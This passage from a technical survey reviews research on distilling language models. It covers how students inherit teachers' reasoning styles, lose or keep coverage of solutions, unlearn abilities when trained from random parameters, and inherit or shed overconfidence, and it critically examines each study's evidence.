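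The researchers compared traces in two ways. Tree similarity depends on how many points one would have to add or remove to turn one tree into the other. Jump similarity compares how often each kind of action follows each other kind, such as a check after a calculation. On both measures, 1 means identical. The table shows how closely two models resembled DeepSeek-R1:

| Test and measure | Qwen2.5-14B (base) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
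|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, tree | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| MATH-500, jumps | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Game of 24, tree | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Game of 24, jumps | 0.873 | 0.905 |

Distillation brought the student closer to its teacher on every measure. This comparison uses the student's actual starting model as the baseline. The largest change was in the order of actions on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The 0.013 change in tree similarity on the same problems is too small to mean much, because a language model generated the tree diagrams and people judged only about 80 per cent of them correct.

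These results show that the student reasons more like the teacher than the base did. They do not establish that the student reasons more like its teacher than like its base, because the table does not compare student and base directly. Zeng and colleagues add that the distilled models explored, checked and backtracked more than their bases, but that their attempted solutions were not correct more often. At 32 billion parameters, the reinforcement-trained QwQ-32B explored and checked more than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that distillation instils less of the habit of searching than reinforcement learning does.

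Prompting alone can produce part of this style in a model that wasn't distilled from R1. When the researchers added up to three of R1's traces to the prompts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the order of the models' actions on MATH-500 became steadily more like R1's. Their accuracy did not consistently improve, and the structure of their solutions showed no clear trend.

### A coding agent and its teacher

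*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compares ten coding agents on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real software problems. One agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen2.5 model trained on the work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study reduces each agent's work to a sequence of actions, such as searching the code, reading a file, making an edit or running a test, and groups common sequences into procedures.

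It then compares how often two agents use each procedure, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence between the student and Claude 3.7 was 0.25, about half that between other pairs of models. Both also had a habit of creating a file and immediately running a test. By Oderinwale's measure, the teacher overused this pair of actions by a factor of 9.7 and the student by a factor of 6.0, and it was the most characteristic pair for these two agents and no others.

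The student still differed from its teacher. A classifier trained to recognise agents from their procedures was right 85.7 per cent of the time, and the student was one of the two easiest to identify. The study also lacks an important comparison, because the Qwen model from which the student started was not among the ten agents. Some of the resemblance may come from the software both agents used, which determines the actions available to them, but several of the less similar agents used it too.

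A coding model distilled from a teacher that uses few procedures may also use few, but this is not necessarily a weakness. Claude 3.7 used 32 procedures for 90 per cent of its work and solved 50.7 per cent of its problems. The older Claude 3 Opus used 44 for the same share of its work and solved 11.7 per cent. Much of the older model's greater variety may have been unproductive.

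## Training experiments on knowledge and range of solutions

Comparisons of released models rarely isolate the effect of distillation, so some researchers train their own students and change one factor at a time. Most of these experiments measure the range of problems a student can solve. A student that stops solving a problem may have lost the ability, or it may still have it but rarely use it.

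### New knowledge and new habits

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, by Kim and colleagues, starts from a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that models trained with RLVR were right more often on a single attempt than their base models, but that with enough attempts the base models solved at least as many problems. By contrast, the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a higher pass@k than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from.

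Kim and colleagues confirmed the result for reinforcement learning with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. On 500 test problems, average accuracy rose from 60.6 to 74.2 per cent, while pass@256 went from 97.2 to 97.0. They attribute this to the algorithm learning by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. If it samples eight attempts and all fail, the problem contributes nothing to training. This happens 92 per cent of the time for a problem with a 1 per cent success rate, so easier problems determine most of what the model learns.

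To find out why distillation differs, the researchers compared two students that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. One was DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They trained the other themselves, on traces meant to teach a way of reasoning without any new mathematics. To avoid new mathematics, they had the base model attempt 7,500 training problems 256 times each and dropped those it never solved. QwQ-32B then solved the rest, and the student trained on up to four correct traces per problem.

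This reasoning-only student scored 68 per cent on the test problems, compared with 60 for the base model. Its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the base model eventually overtook it. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. On the 2025 AIME, which has 30 hard problems, DeepSeek's student solved 70.0 per cent within 256 attempts (pass@256) and the base model solved 56.7 per cent, a difference of four problems. Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 did not improve its score.

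The base model solved 18 of the test problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's student never solved 2 of these, and the reasoning-only student never solved 7. Some of these failures are due to chance, because a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 37 per cent of the time. If the 18 problems were spread evenly between one and four successes, two or three would drop to zero even if the model had not changed. DeepSeek's student therefore shows no sign of loss on these problems, while the reasoning-only student probably got worse.

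Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. They argue that learning a reasoning style alone raises accuracy but makes the student worse at the hardest problems. The experiment gives this less support than it seems to, because the base model had solved 97.2 per cent of the 7,500 training problems at least once, and filtering out the ones it had never solved removed only about 210. The two students differed far more in their teachers and training data. One learned from DeepSeek's full set of about 800,000 samples, and the other from at most 29,000 of QwQ's traces on one set of mathematics problems. The larger set probably contained new knowledge, but the researchers inferred this and did not measure it. A better test would use one teacher and a fixed number of traces, and vary only whether the problems required facts the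 student lacked.

Whatever the explanation, heavy distillation does not have to shrink the range of problems a model can solve. The student with far more distillation had the wider range of the two.

### Several solutions to one problem

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for why SFT can raise accuracy while lowering pass@k. They attribute the drop in pass@k to points where a solution could have gone several ways, which they call forks in the road. A trace shows which way the solver went but often not why, so the student may learn to choose confidently without learning how to choose well.

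They first tested this with puzzles in which two chains of variables start from one known value. For example, a puzzle might give v = 3, o = v + 6 and b = v + 16, then continue each chain for several more steps. The task is to find the last value in one of the chains. They fine-tuned small models on 6,400 solved puzzles. In one version, the solutions worked forward from the known value, so the first step required choosing a chain. In the other, the solutions worked backward from the target, which required no choice.

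Models trained on backward solutions soon solved nearly every puzzle. Those trained on forward solutions kept improving on the first attempt, but their pass@k for large k rose and then fell. By the end of training they were highly confident in their first step even when it was wrong, which removes the benefit of trying again. For example, a model that picks either chain with equal probability, and makes no other mistakes, is right half the time on one attempt and over 99 per cent of the time within eight. A model that always picks the same chain for a given puzzle, and picks correctly on 60 per cent of puzzles, scores 60 per cent however many attempts it gets.

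The researchers then added a line to the start of each forward solution that listed the variables the target depended on and named the correct first step. After 16 passes through this data, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 93 per cent of puzzles on the first attempt and nearly all of them within 32, so the forward direction did not cause the loss. The added line works back from the target, so the model had learned to search before choosing. Traces from reasoning models often include some of the search, which may make them less harmful to train on than bare solutions.

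A second test used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with half the solutions written as Python code and half in prose. One dataset had only one kind of solution for each problem, while the other had both. With one kind per problem, accuracy on the first attempt kept rising, but pass@k for large k fell sharply late in training. With both kinds, pass@k for large k fell only slightly.

The researchers found the reason by sampling 64 solutions to each test problem. Models that had seen one kind of solution per problem wrote mostly code for some test problems and mostly prose for others, while models that had seen both kinds for each problem used a more even mix. The range of solutions had collapsed within individual problems, though the pooled answers would still include plenty of both kinds. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model.

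Repeating problems in a distillation set with different solutions, as Olmo's developers did, should help preserve coverage if the solutions use different methods. It will help less if one teacher solves each problem the same way every time and changes only the wording.

### Changing the first word

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether distilled models could still produce the missing solutions. Some of DeepSeek's distilled models reason very differently depending on the first word of their reasoning trace. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave a short solution and the wrong answer, 116. When they made its trace begin with "Okay", the model worked through the sum in two ways and correctly answered 146.

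More reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B immediately gave Athens as the capital of Greece when its trace began with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki when the trace began with "Okay". Researchers who tested only the "Okay" opening would have recorded this fact as missing.

The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on mathematics solutions and started each attempt with a token chosen at random from the model's eight most likely first tokens. With this method, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a pass@64 of 92 per cent after one pass through the data and 91 per cent after eight. With ordinary sampling, coverage fell in the later passes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training had suppressed the other solutions without erasing them.

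They also consider the first token a better point to intervene than the model's output as a whole, but the evidence for this is weaker. After eight passes, raising the temperature to 1.3 gave a pass@64 of 90 per cent, almost as high as intervening at the first token. Both methods recovered solutions that ordinary sampling rarely found, which shows that much of the coverage had survived.

### When the teacher has a solution to copy

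Self-distillation can narrow a student in a different way. As the theory predicts, a teacher that sees one correct solution favours attempts that resemble it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this by training two models on four sets of science questions, once with self-distillation and once with reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores in per cent:

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
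|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation gave better results than reinforcement training with one attempt but worse results with 16. The difference was largest for Olmo on biology, where going from one attempt to 16 raised the reinforcement-trained model's score from 50.2 to 80.9 per cent but the self-distilled model's only from 53.4 to 56.4 per cent.

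However, these are multiple-choice questions, on which pass@16 is a poor measure of ability. A model that guessed at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99 per cent of the time. The reinforcement-trained models may have kept useful alternatives or may only have guessed more widely.

A path-finding task avoids this problem. Each graph had several routes from a start point, and more than one led to a valid target. Some valid routes were short and others long, so a model could do well in training by learning only the short ones. In the hardest test, the researchers cut the routes to one of the two targets. Models that had learned a variety of routes solved some of these graphs, but self-distilled models solved almost none. The self-distilled models had also explored the fewest kinds of route in ordinary tests.

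The researchers repeated the path-finding experiment, giving the teacher sets of outside demonstrations that ranged from fairly uniform to very diverse, but the students ended up with little diversity every time. In the GSM8K experiment, varied solutions did preserve coverage. A likely reason for the difference is that SFT trains the student to reproduce each solution, whereas in the path-finding experiment the demonstrations only influence how the teacher scores the student's own attempts. If the student never produces an unusual route, the teacher has little chance to reward it, even when the demonstrations include it.

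Token entropy is often used to monitor diversity, but it was misleading here. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the reinforcement-trained ones but lower pass@16.

### Expressions of uncertainty

A solution in the prompt also changes how a model reasons. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only some of the time. Without a solution in its prompt, the model was right in 30 per cent of attempts, wrote about 13,000 tokens per attempt and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm" 183 times. With a full solution, it was right in 98 per cent of attempts, wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words 9 times.

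They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either without help or with the solution in view. The scores are percentages:

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

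Both sets contained only correct answers by the same model, so neither errors nor an unfamiliar author can explain the collapse in the last row. The answers written with help rely on a solution that the student will not have when it is used. Kim, Luo and colleagues emphasize the missing expressions of uncertainty, which they consider part of the reasoning because such expressions mark points where the model reconsiders.

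This experiment cannot isolate the effect of those words, because the answers written with help were also about a seventh as long and had lost most of their exploration and checking along with the hesitation. The researchers therefore ran reinforcement learning with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though the damage was smaller than under self-distillation. This is better evidence that the words matter, but training a model to avoid words such as "check" may also reduce how much it checks its work.

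On-policy self-distillation caused similar damage. When the teacher saw the full solution, including its reasoning, the student's accuracy fell by about 40 per cent on AIME 2024 and 15 per cent on AMC 2023. The loss was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up. Reinforcement learning on the same training problems raised the AIME 2024 score from 54.7 to 56.0 per cent.

Yet self-distillation improves results in chemistry, while also making answers shorter and less hesitant. Kim, Luo and colleagues think the difference comes from how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test uses the same types. The mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests include types of problem the model did not see in training.

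To test this, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly produced high training scores and answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, self-distillation's training score fell behind that of reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, self-distillation reduced performance most when the training set was smallest. Tests only on problems like those in training would have shown the faster learning and shorter answers but not this decline.

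### Damage in only one mode

Training on another model's answers can also give a student a style of reasoning that it uses badly. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned several students on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests, then tested them on unrelated tasks. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on following instructions, but some did much worse on mathematics that needs long reasoning, even when the teacher was stronger than the student.

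To test whether training had damaged the students' general ability or only taught them a worse way to reason in some contexts, the researchers fine-tuned students on an even mix of examples labelled mode A, for the student's own style, or mode B, for the teacher's. They then tested each student under both labels. Mathematics scores fell in mode B but not in mode A. Since the same parameters produced both results, the training had not destroyed the ability.

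This test may understate the damage done by ordinary distillation, which doesn't give the student the continued practice in its own style that the mode A examples provided. A second experiment partly answers this objection. Students were trained only on replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then briefly on chat replies they had written before the first fine-tuning. They usually recovered most of their mathematics scores, even though the chat replies were not answers to the test problems and were too few to teach the mathematics again.

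Other checks also suggested that reasoning style was the cause. A Qwen student's score improved quickly when its answer was started with part of the answer it would have given before training. Training on lists of numbers from the Llama model, which contain no reasoning, did much less harm than training on its chat replies. This is consistent with s1.1 doing much better on an exam when it answered from a summary of its reasoning.

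Some of the loss was irreversible. One damaged Qwen model came closer to its original score as the number of attempts rose to 64, but did not catch up. When the researchers trained all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead of a small added set, the model got worse in both modes and did not fully recover. The training runs were also light compared with the two million traces used to train Olmo 3 Think. They show that a large drop in score can come mostly from suppression, but suppression's share of the drop could be different after much heavier distillation.

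### Students with nothing to fall back on

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared pretrained students with students that started from random parameters. They studied unlearning, which means removing a particular ability from a model, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. Existing methods tend to only hide the ability, so a little fine-tuning brings it back.

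The first experiment used a 100-million-parameter model trained on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical teacher trained on English only. Two students were then trained to match the teacher's probabilities on text in both languages. One student was the bilingual model, and the other started from random parameters. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly, so their outputs didn't show that one of them had previously been trained on Korean.

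The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned both students on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result. Matching a narrow teacher had therefore left much of the first student's knowledge in its parameters, even though its outputs no longer showed it.

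Next, the researchers used teachers that did have the unwanted ability but had been trained not to show it. Students that started from random parameters learned the teacher's other abilities from its outputs, but were much slower than their teachers to relearn the hidden one. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model that had never had it. The result was weaker for one unlearning method in arithmetic, where the teacher had poorly separated the abilities to keep from those to remove.

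Lee and colleagues also tried starting points between these two extremes. They shrank the teacher's parameters, added random noise, and then used distillation to repair the damaged copy. More damage made relearning slower but required more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method made relearning as slow as it is for a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much compute as training from scratch.

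The effect of a narrow teacher on base knowledge therefore depends on whether the student was pretrained. A pretrained student may stop showing knowledge that the teacher does not show, but further training can often bring it back. A student trained from scratch never acquires that knowledge, so further training would have to teach it for the first time.

### Distillation during pretraining

Distillation from the start of training can also widen a student's range of solutions. For *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on ordinary text. Some had only normal pretraining, while others also learned by logit distillation from Llama-3.1-8B.

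After training on 125 billion tokens, the distilled and normal models did about equally well on GSM8K problems with a single attempt. With 16 attempts, the distilled model solved 27 or 28 per cent of the problems and the normal model solved 23 per cent. When the teacher's probabilities made up 90 per cent of the training signal, the student also solved more problems with 16 attempts than a normal model trained on twice as much text. This was true on GSM8K, on a harder mathematics test and on a programming test.

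The gain comes from text that could continue in many ways. A sentence that begins "I work at" has only one ending in any given document, but a teacher model can assign probability to "a hospital", "a gym" and "a restaurant" at once. Goyal and colleagues calculate the advantage for a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. If up to p words can follow a given word, learning their probabilities to within ε from text alone takes roughly p/ε² examples of that word. With 50 possible words and an error of 0.1, that is about 5,000 examples, whereas one is enough if a perfect teacher supplies the probabilities.

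Cha and Cho's students, by contrast, lost coverage. They trained on text sampled from a selective teacher, while the students here trained on human text and the teacher's full probabilities. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the results differ because varied text is hard to sample from a teacher.

They also compared base, instruct and reinforcement-trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The reinforcement-trained teacher produced the best students, even on tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning. These tests measured accuracy, so the students could still have inherited a narrower range of answers.

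The method could make students worse at some uses of the prompt. Goyal and colleagues tested whether the students could find a fact hidden in a long text, and whether they would answer from a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training. The distilled student did better than the normal model when it had trained on much less text than its teacher, but did worse on both tests once student and teacher had trained on the same trillion tokens. It still did better on ordinary reading comprehension.

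Both of the affected tasks involve copying a specific item from earlier in the text, so the next token is nearly certain and ordinary text supplies it unambiguously. An imperfect teacher gives some probability to wrong tokens, which makes the training signal less clear. When the researchers ignored the teacher at the 15 per cent of positions where it was most certain, the student recovered part of the performance it had lost on both tests. Ignoring the teacher at 30 per cent of positions brought no further improvement on these tests and lowered scores on standard benchmarks.

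## Training experiments on confidence

A student's confidence can change independently of how many problems it can solve. In training experiments, the change depends on whether the student has to copy the teacher's probabilities, its preferred answers or its numerical confidence ratings.

### Full probabilities or only the top choice

In the simplest comparison, from *Distillation Scaling Laws*, researchers trained students with 198 million parameters from scratch on ordinary web text. Some students learned the teacher's full probabilities for the next token, and others learned only the teacher's most likely token. Confidence here means the probability a model gives to its most likely next token, and the model is right if that token comes next in the real text. The teachers were almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4 to 0.6 per cent.

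The students that learned the teacher's full probabilities were also well calibrated. Those that learned only the teacher's top choice were overconfident, and most of their predictions fell in the highest confidence band. This is expected from the training objective, since a student trained on the top choice alone learns to be certain of it. These students were less overconfident when their teachers were larger, probably because larger teachers' top choices were right more often.

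Longer training made the two groups differ more. When the researchers increased the training text from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion, ECE fell for the students that learned full probabilities and rose for the others. More data brought each student closer to its training target, which for the second group was certainty.

The results also depend on what counts as a correct answer. When the researchers scored the students against the teacher's top choice instead of the real text, the top-choice students were well calibrated and the full-probability students were underconfident. A test scored only against the teacher's answers would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. As the theory of semantic calibration implies, a student can be well calibrated when predicting its teacher and still be overconfident about the world.

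*Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) examines training a student on the teacher's probabilities for only the K most likely tokens, which falls between using the full probabilities and using the top choice alone. Developers often do this because storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space. In experiments with 300-million-parameter students, the teacher was again almost perfectly calibrated, but students trained this way were strongly miscalibrated, and more so as K fell. With fewer than 25 tokens, they also predicted text worse than a model trained without a teacher. One likely reason is that dropping the unlikely tokens inflates the probabilities of the rest. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, keeping only those and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the first to 0.625.

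### Inheriting an overconfident teacher

The teachers in the scaling study had only been pretrained. Post-trained teachers are often overconfident, and a student can inherit their overconfidence. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to teach an 86-million-parameter classifier to answer algebra questions with five options each. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5 per cent, but its accuracy was 44.7 per cent. After logit distillation, the student's average confidence was 48 per cent, but its accuracy was 26.6 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent or so expected from guessing.

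For comparison, Brown and Russell trained a second student on a probe's predictions instead of the teacher's output. A probe is a small network that takes as input a model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes on the way to its output. They trained the probe on the correct answers to predict the right option, and it reached 50.3 per cent accuracy with 52 per cent confidence. The second student reached 29.4 per cent accuracy with 35.5 per cent confidence. Its overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) was therefore about 6 points, compared with 21 for the first student.

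The students probably inherited their calibration, because both had the same design and the better-calibrated source produced the better-calibrated student. Small classifiers can become overconfident without a teacher, so attributing the whole 21 points to the teacher would also require measuring the confidence of a student trained on the correct answers alone. *FIRST* (2024), an earlier proposal, recalibrates the probabilities of a fine-tuned teacher's five most likely tokens before the student learns from them.

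A student model can also pick up overconfidence from its teacher's text alone. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary sequence distillation to train the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 traces from the reasoning version, each of which ended with a stated confidence. On three sets of factual questions from outside the training data, the student was almost as badly calibrated as its teacher, with an ECE of 0.522 compared with 0.542.

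### Higher confidence, smaller gap

Self-distillation has a more specific risk, because the teacher sees information that the student will not have. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on two instruct models, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The models answered multiple-choice chemistry questions or chose the right call to a software tool, and then stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect of SDFT, a method in which the teacher sees a correct demonstration. All figures are percentages, and the gap is in percentage points:

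| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 31.0 | 49.1 | 89.7 | 97.2 | 58.7 | 48.1 |
| Qwen, tools | 64.7 | 67.6 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 33.8 | 45.2 | 83.1 | 88.2 | 49.3 | 43.0 |
| Olmo, tools | 54.4 | 67.6 | 91.1 | 98.1 | 36.7 | 30.5 |

Zhang and colleagues' figures show the gap shrinking in all four cases with self-distillation, although they write that self-distillation widens it and makes overconfidence worse. The gap also shrank in all four cases with SDPO, a related method in which the teacher sees one of the student's own successful attempts.

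Still, confidence rose every time. The trained models have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, so they would mislead users less on average, but their higher confidence gives users less warning that an answer may be wrong. After training, the Qwen model still got about half the chemistry questions wrong, while stating 97 per cent confidence on average. Had its accuracy improved while its confidence stayed at 89.7 per cent, the gap would have fallen to 40.6 points instead of 48.1.

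Most of the overconfidence was there before self-distillation began. Both starting models had already been post-trained and were badly overconfident, like the instruct models that Yoon and colleagues compared with models distilled from R1. The experiment therefore does not show what self-distillation would do to a well-calibrated base model.

Signs of harm are clearer when the test differs from the training task. Gains in confidence carried over to the new task more reliably than gains in accuracy. After training on tools, the Olmo model's confidence on chemistry rose from 83.1 to 90.3 per cent while its accuracy fell from 33.8 to 32.9, so the gap between them grew from 49.3 to 57.4 points. The Qwen model's accuracy on chemistry rose from 31.0 to 36.7 per cent, but its confidence rose about as much.

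Confidence can also stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measure how often a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, so ties count as failures. For Qwen on tools, this figure fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT, because nearly every answer had a confidence close to 1. But for Olmo on tools, it rose from 0.351 to 0.503.

Zhang and colleagues blame the teacher's extra information, but there is also a simpler possible explanation. The demonstrations in the SDFT teacher's prompt gave the solution and ended with a stated confidence of 1.0, which the teacher could have copied. An experiment that kept the solution but removed the confidence number would separate the two causes.

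### Replacing the stated number

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose changes the confidence the student copies and leaves the rest of self-distillation alone:

1. The student answers a question and states its confidence.
2. It answers the same question eight more times without help, and an automatic checker marks the answers. If five are right, the success rate is 0.625.
3. The training program replaces the confidence in the student's first answer with 0.625.
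4. It makes the same replacement in the demonstration that the teacher sees.
5. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the revised text, using reverse KL as before.

The program recalculates success rates during training, so the targets rise as the student improves. With only one extra attempt, every target would be 0 or 1, which would again teach the student to state extreme confidence. The researchers found that four attempts were too few and more than eight added little benefit. SDPO already samples several attempts per question, so the method needs no extra ones there.

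For Qwen on chemistry, this cut ECE from 0.486 under SDFT to 0.266 and left accuracy about the same, at 50.0 per cent. It also overshot, lowering average confidence to 38.2 per cent and leaving the model underconfident by 11.8 points. In one tool test, which asked for a Bible verse lookup, both versions of the model wrongly added settings that the user had not requested. The ordinary student stated a confidence of 1.00 and the corrected one stated 0.10.

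Zhang and colleagues highlight that, on tools, the corrected Qwen model's average confidence was within 0.7 points of its accuracy. The gap was this small because overconfidence on some answers offset underconfidence on others, and the model's ECE was still 0.228. A model could, for example, state 50 per cent confidence on questions it always gets right and 100 per cent on an equal number that it gets right half the time. Its confidence and accuracy would both average 75 per cent, but its confidence would be off by 50 points in each group.

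The correction carried over to new tasks unevenly. Training Qwen on tools lowered its ECE on chemistry from 0.587 to 0.358, but training it on chemistry barely lowered its ECE on tools, from 0.324 to 0.307.

Success rates have a further weakness as targets, because every answer to a question gets the same one. If a model gets a question right half the time, its right and wrong answers both receive a target of 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this for a method with such targets. When tested on one right and one wrong answer to each question, the targets had an AUROC of 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

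### Taking confidence from inside the model

Xi and colleagues replaced the model's stated confidence with a number from a probe. They trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict, from the hidden state just before the final answer, whether that answer would be right. On EntityQuestions, which was not in its training data, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.014, compared with 0.529 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. The model's hidden state therefore contained a good estimate of its accuracy that did not appear in its text.

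To put this estimate into words, the researchers had the reasoning model answer each training question 20 times at a high temperature. They scored every trace with the probe and replaced the stated confidence with that score, both in the reasoning and at the end. A second language model then selected traces whose wording fitted the new number. In one trace, the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture, with 85 per cent confidence, which the researchers changed to 66 to match the probe's score. Finally, they fine-tuned the base version of the model on the revised traces, so the finished student doesn't need the probe.

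The table compares the ECE of students whose training traces had confidence from different sources. The right-hand column averages the three question sets from outside the training data:

| Model | TriviaQA | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Student, original stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Student, success rate for each question | 0.093 | 0.227 |
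| Student, probe score for each trace | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Student, average probe score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

All four students had nearly the same accuracy, so the differences come from the confidence they learned to state. The last three also trained with extra weight on the confidence number, but this had little effect. Without the extra weight, the student with a probe score for each trace still had an ECE of 0.129 on the other questions.

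The probe worked better than success rates, which is surprising because success rates were the more accurate estimates of how often the model answered each training question correctly. Xi and colleagues tested mixtures of the two and found that the probe's advantage came from how it ranked the traces. ECE on other questions was 0.145 when they ranked traces by probe score but used the success rates' range of values, and 0.233 when they ranked by success rate and used the probe's values. They suggest that a student can learn the probe's ranking because it comes from the model's own hidden states. In their view, success rates also vary in ways that those states do not reflect, and the student can only memorise that variation question by question.

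The researchers also compared their student with one trained by ConfTuner, an existing method that corrects only the final confidence number. The ConfTuner student's ECE on other questions was nearly as low, at 0.125. But when its reasoning also mentioned a confidence, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for the probe-trained student. The ConfTuner student's reasoning could therefore mislead a reader even though the final number was reasonable.

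The probe is better at identifying questions the model can answer than at telling which of several answers to the same question is right. It also fails when the model is confidently wrong. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in all four orders of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

### Combining correct answers with a teacher's probabilities

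A different approach is to train on the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities together. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, did this for a family of decision models, which choose among the answers offered without writing any text. If y is the correct answer, q the teacher's distribution and p the student's, the loss is

−0.3 log p(y) + 0.7 KL(q‖p),

where the second term is forward KL. When the teacher is less than 80 per cent sure of its immediate answer, q is the average of its distributions before and after written reasoning.

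This loss only partly corrects the overconfidence a student learns from its teacher. Suppose the teacher is 85 per cent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 per cent, and the student cannot tell the questions apart. The student minimises the loss with a confidence of 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 85, or 77.5 per cent, so 17.5 of the teacher's 25 points of overconfidence remain. Brown and Russell used the same loss weights, and their logit-distilled student was still badly overconfident.

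GLiDE was much better calibrated. On a public leaderboard's calibration sample, the 27-billion-parameter version had an average confidence of 82.6 per cent, an accuracy of 81.5 per cent and an ECE of 2.0 per cent. The other nine models in the top ten were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 points. Other parts of GLiDE's training may explain more of this than the loss does. In the final stage, the developers combined several teachers and weighted each one by testing them against correct answers, which can also flatten an overconfident distribution. For knowledge questions with an "I don't know" option, they based the target on the student's confidence instead of the teachers', so that it reflects what the student can do, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues.

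The experiments do not isolate any of these causes. Replacing correct answers with teacher probabilities raised accuracy from 88.4 to 89.2 per cent in a single run, but that comparison did not measure calibration. Even the finished model had an ECE of 7.5 per cent on knowledge questions.

A well-calibrated teacher does not always produce a well-calibrated student. GLiDE's developers trained smaller versions of the model to match the full distributions of a later 27-billion-parameter version, whose ECE was 2.1 per cent. The 9-billion-parameter student had an ECE of 1.7 per cent, but the students with 2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters had ECEs of 6.6 and 7.6 per cent. A small student may be copying confidence that depends on facts only the larger model has.

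### Confidence without an answer key

Except for the two studies of students trained from scratch, these experiments all use questions with right or wrong answers. Much of what a base model predicts has no such answer. A model might state well-calibrated confidence on factual questions but have lost the ability to predict what a grandmother, rather than a doctor, would recommend for a cold.

The repairs are not designed to restore that ability. Zhang and colleagues change the confidence stated at the end of an answer and leave the training signal for the answer itself almost untouched. If self-distillation has narrowed the student's range of answers, their method will make its stated confidence more accurate but leave the range narrow. Xi and colleagues likewise found that changing the confidence in the traces had almost no effect on accuracy.

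*Distillation Scaling Laws* measures predictions of ordinary text, but its standard expected calibration error (ECE) considers only the most likely token. Suppose two models both give "hospital" a probability of 0.6 after "I work at the". One gives the remaining 0.4 to "school", and the other spreads it over fifty workplaces in realistic proportions. If the next word is "hospital" 60 per cent of the time, both models score perfectly, although only the second predicts the full range of people who might be speaking.

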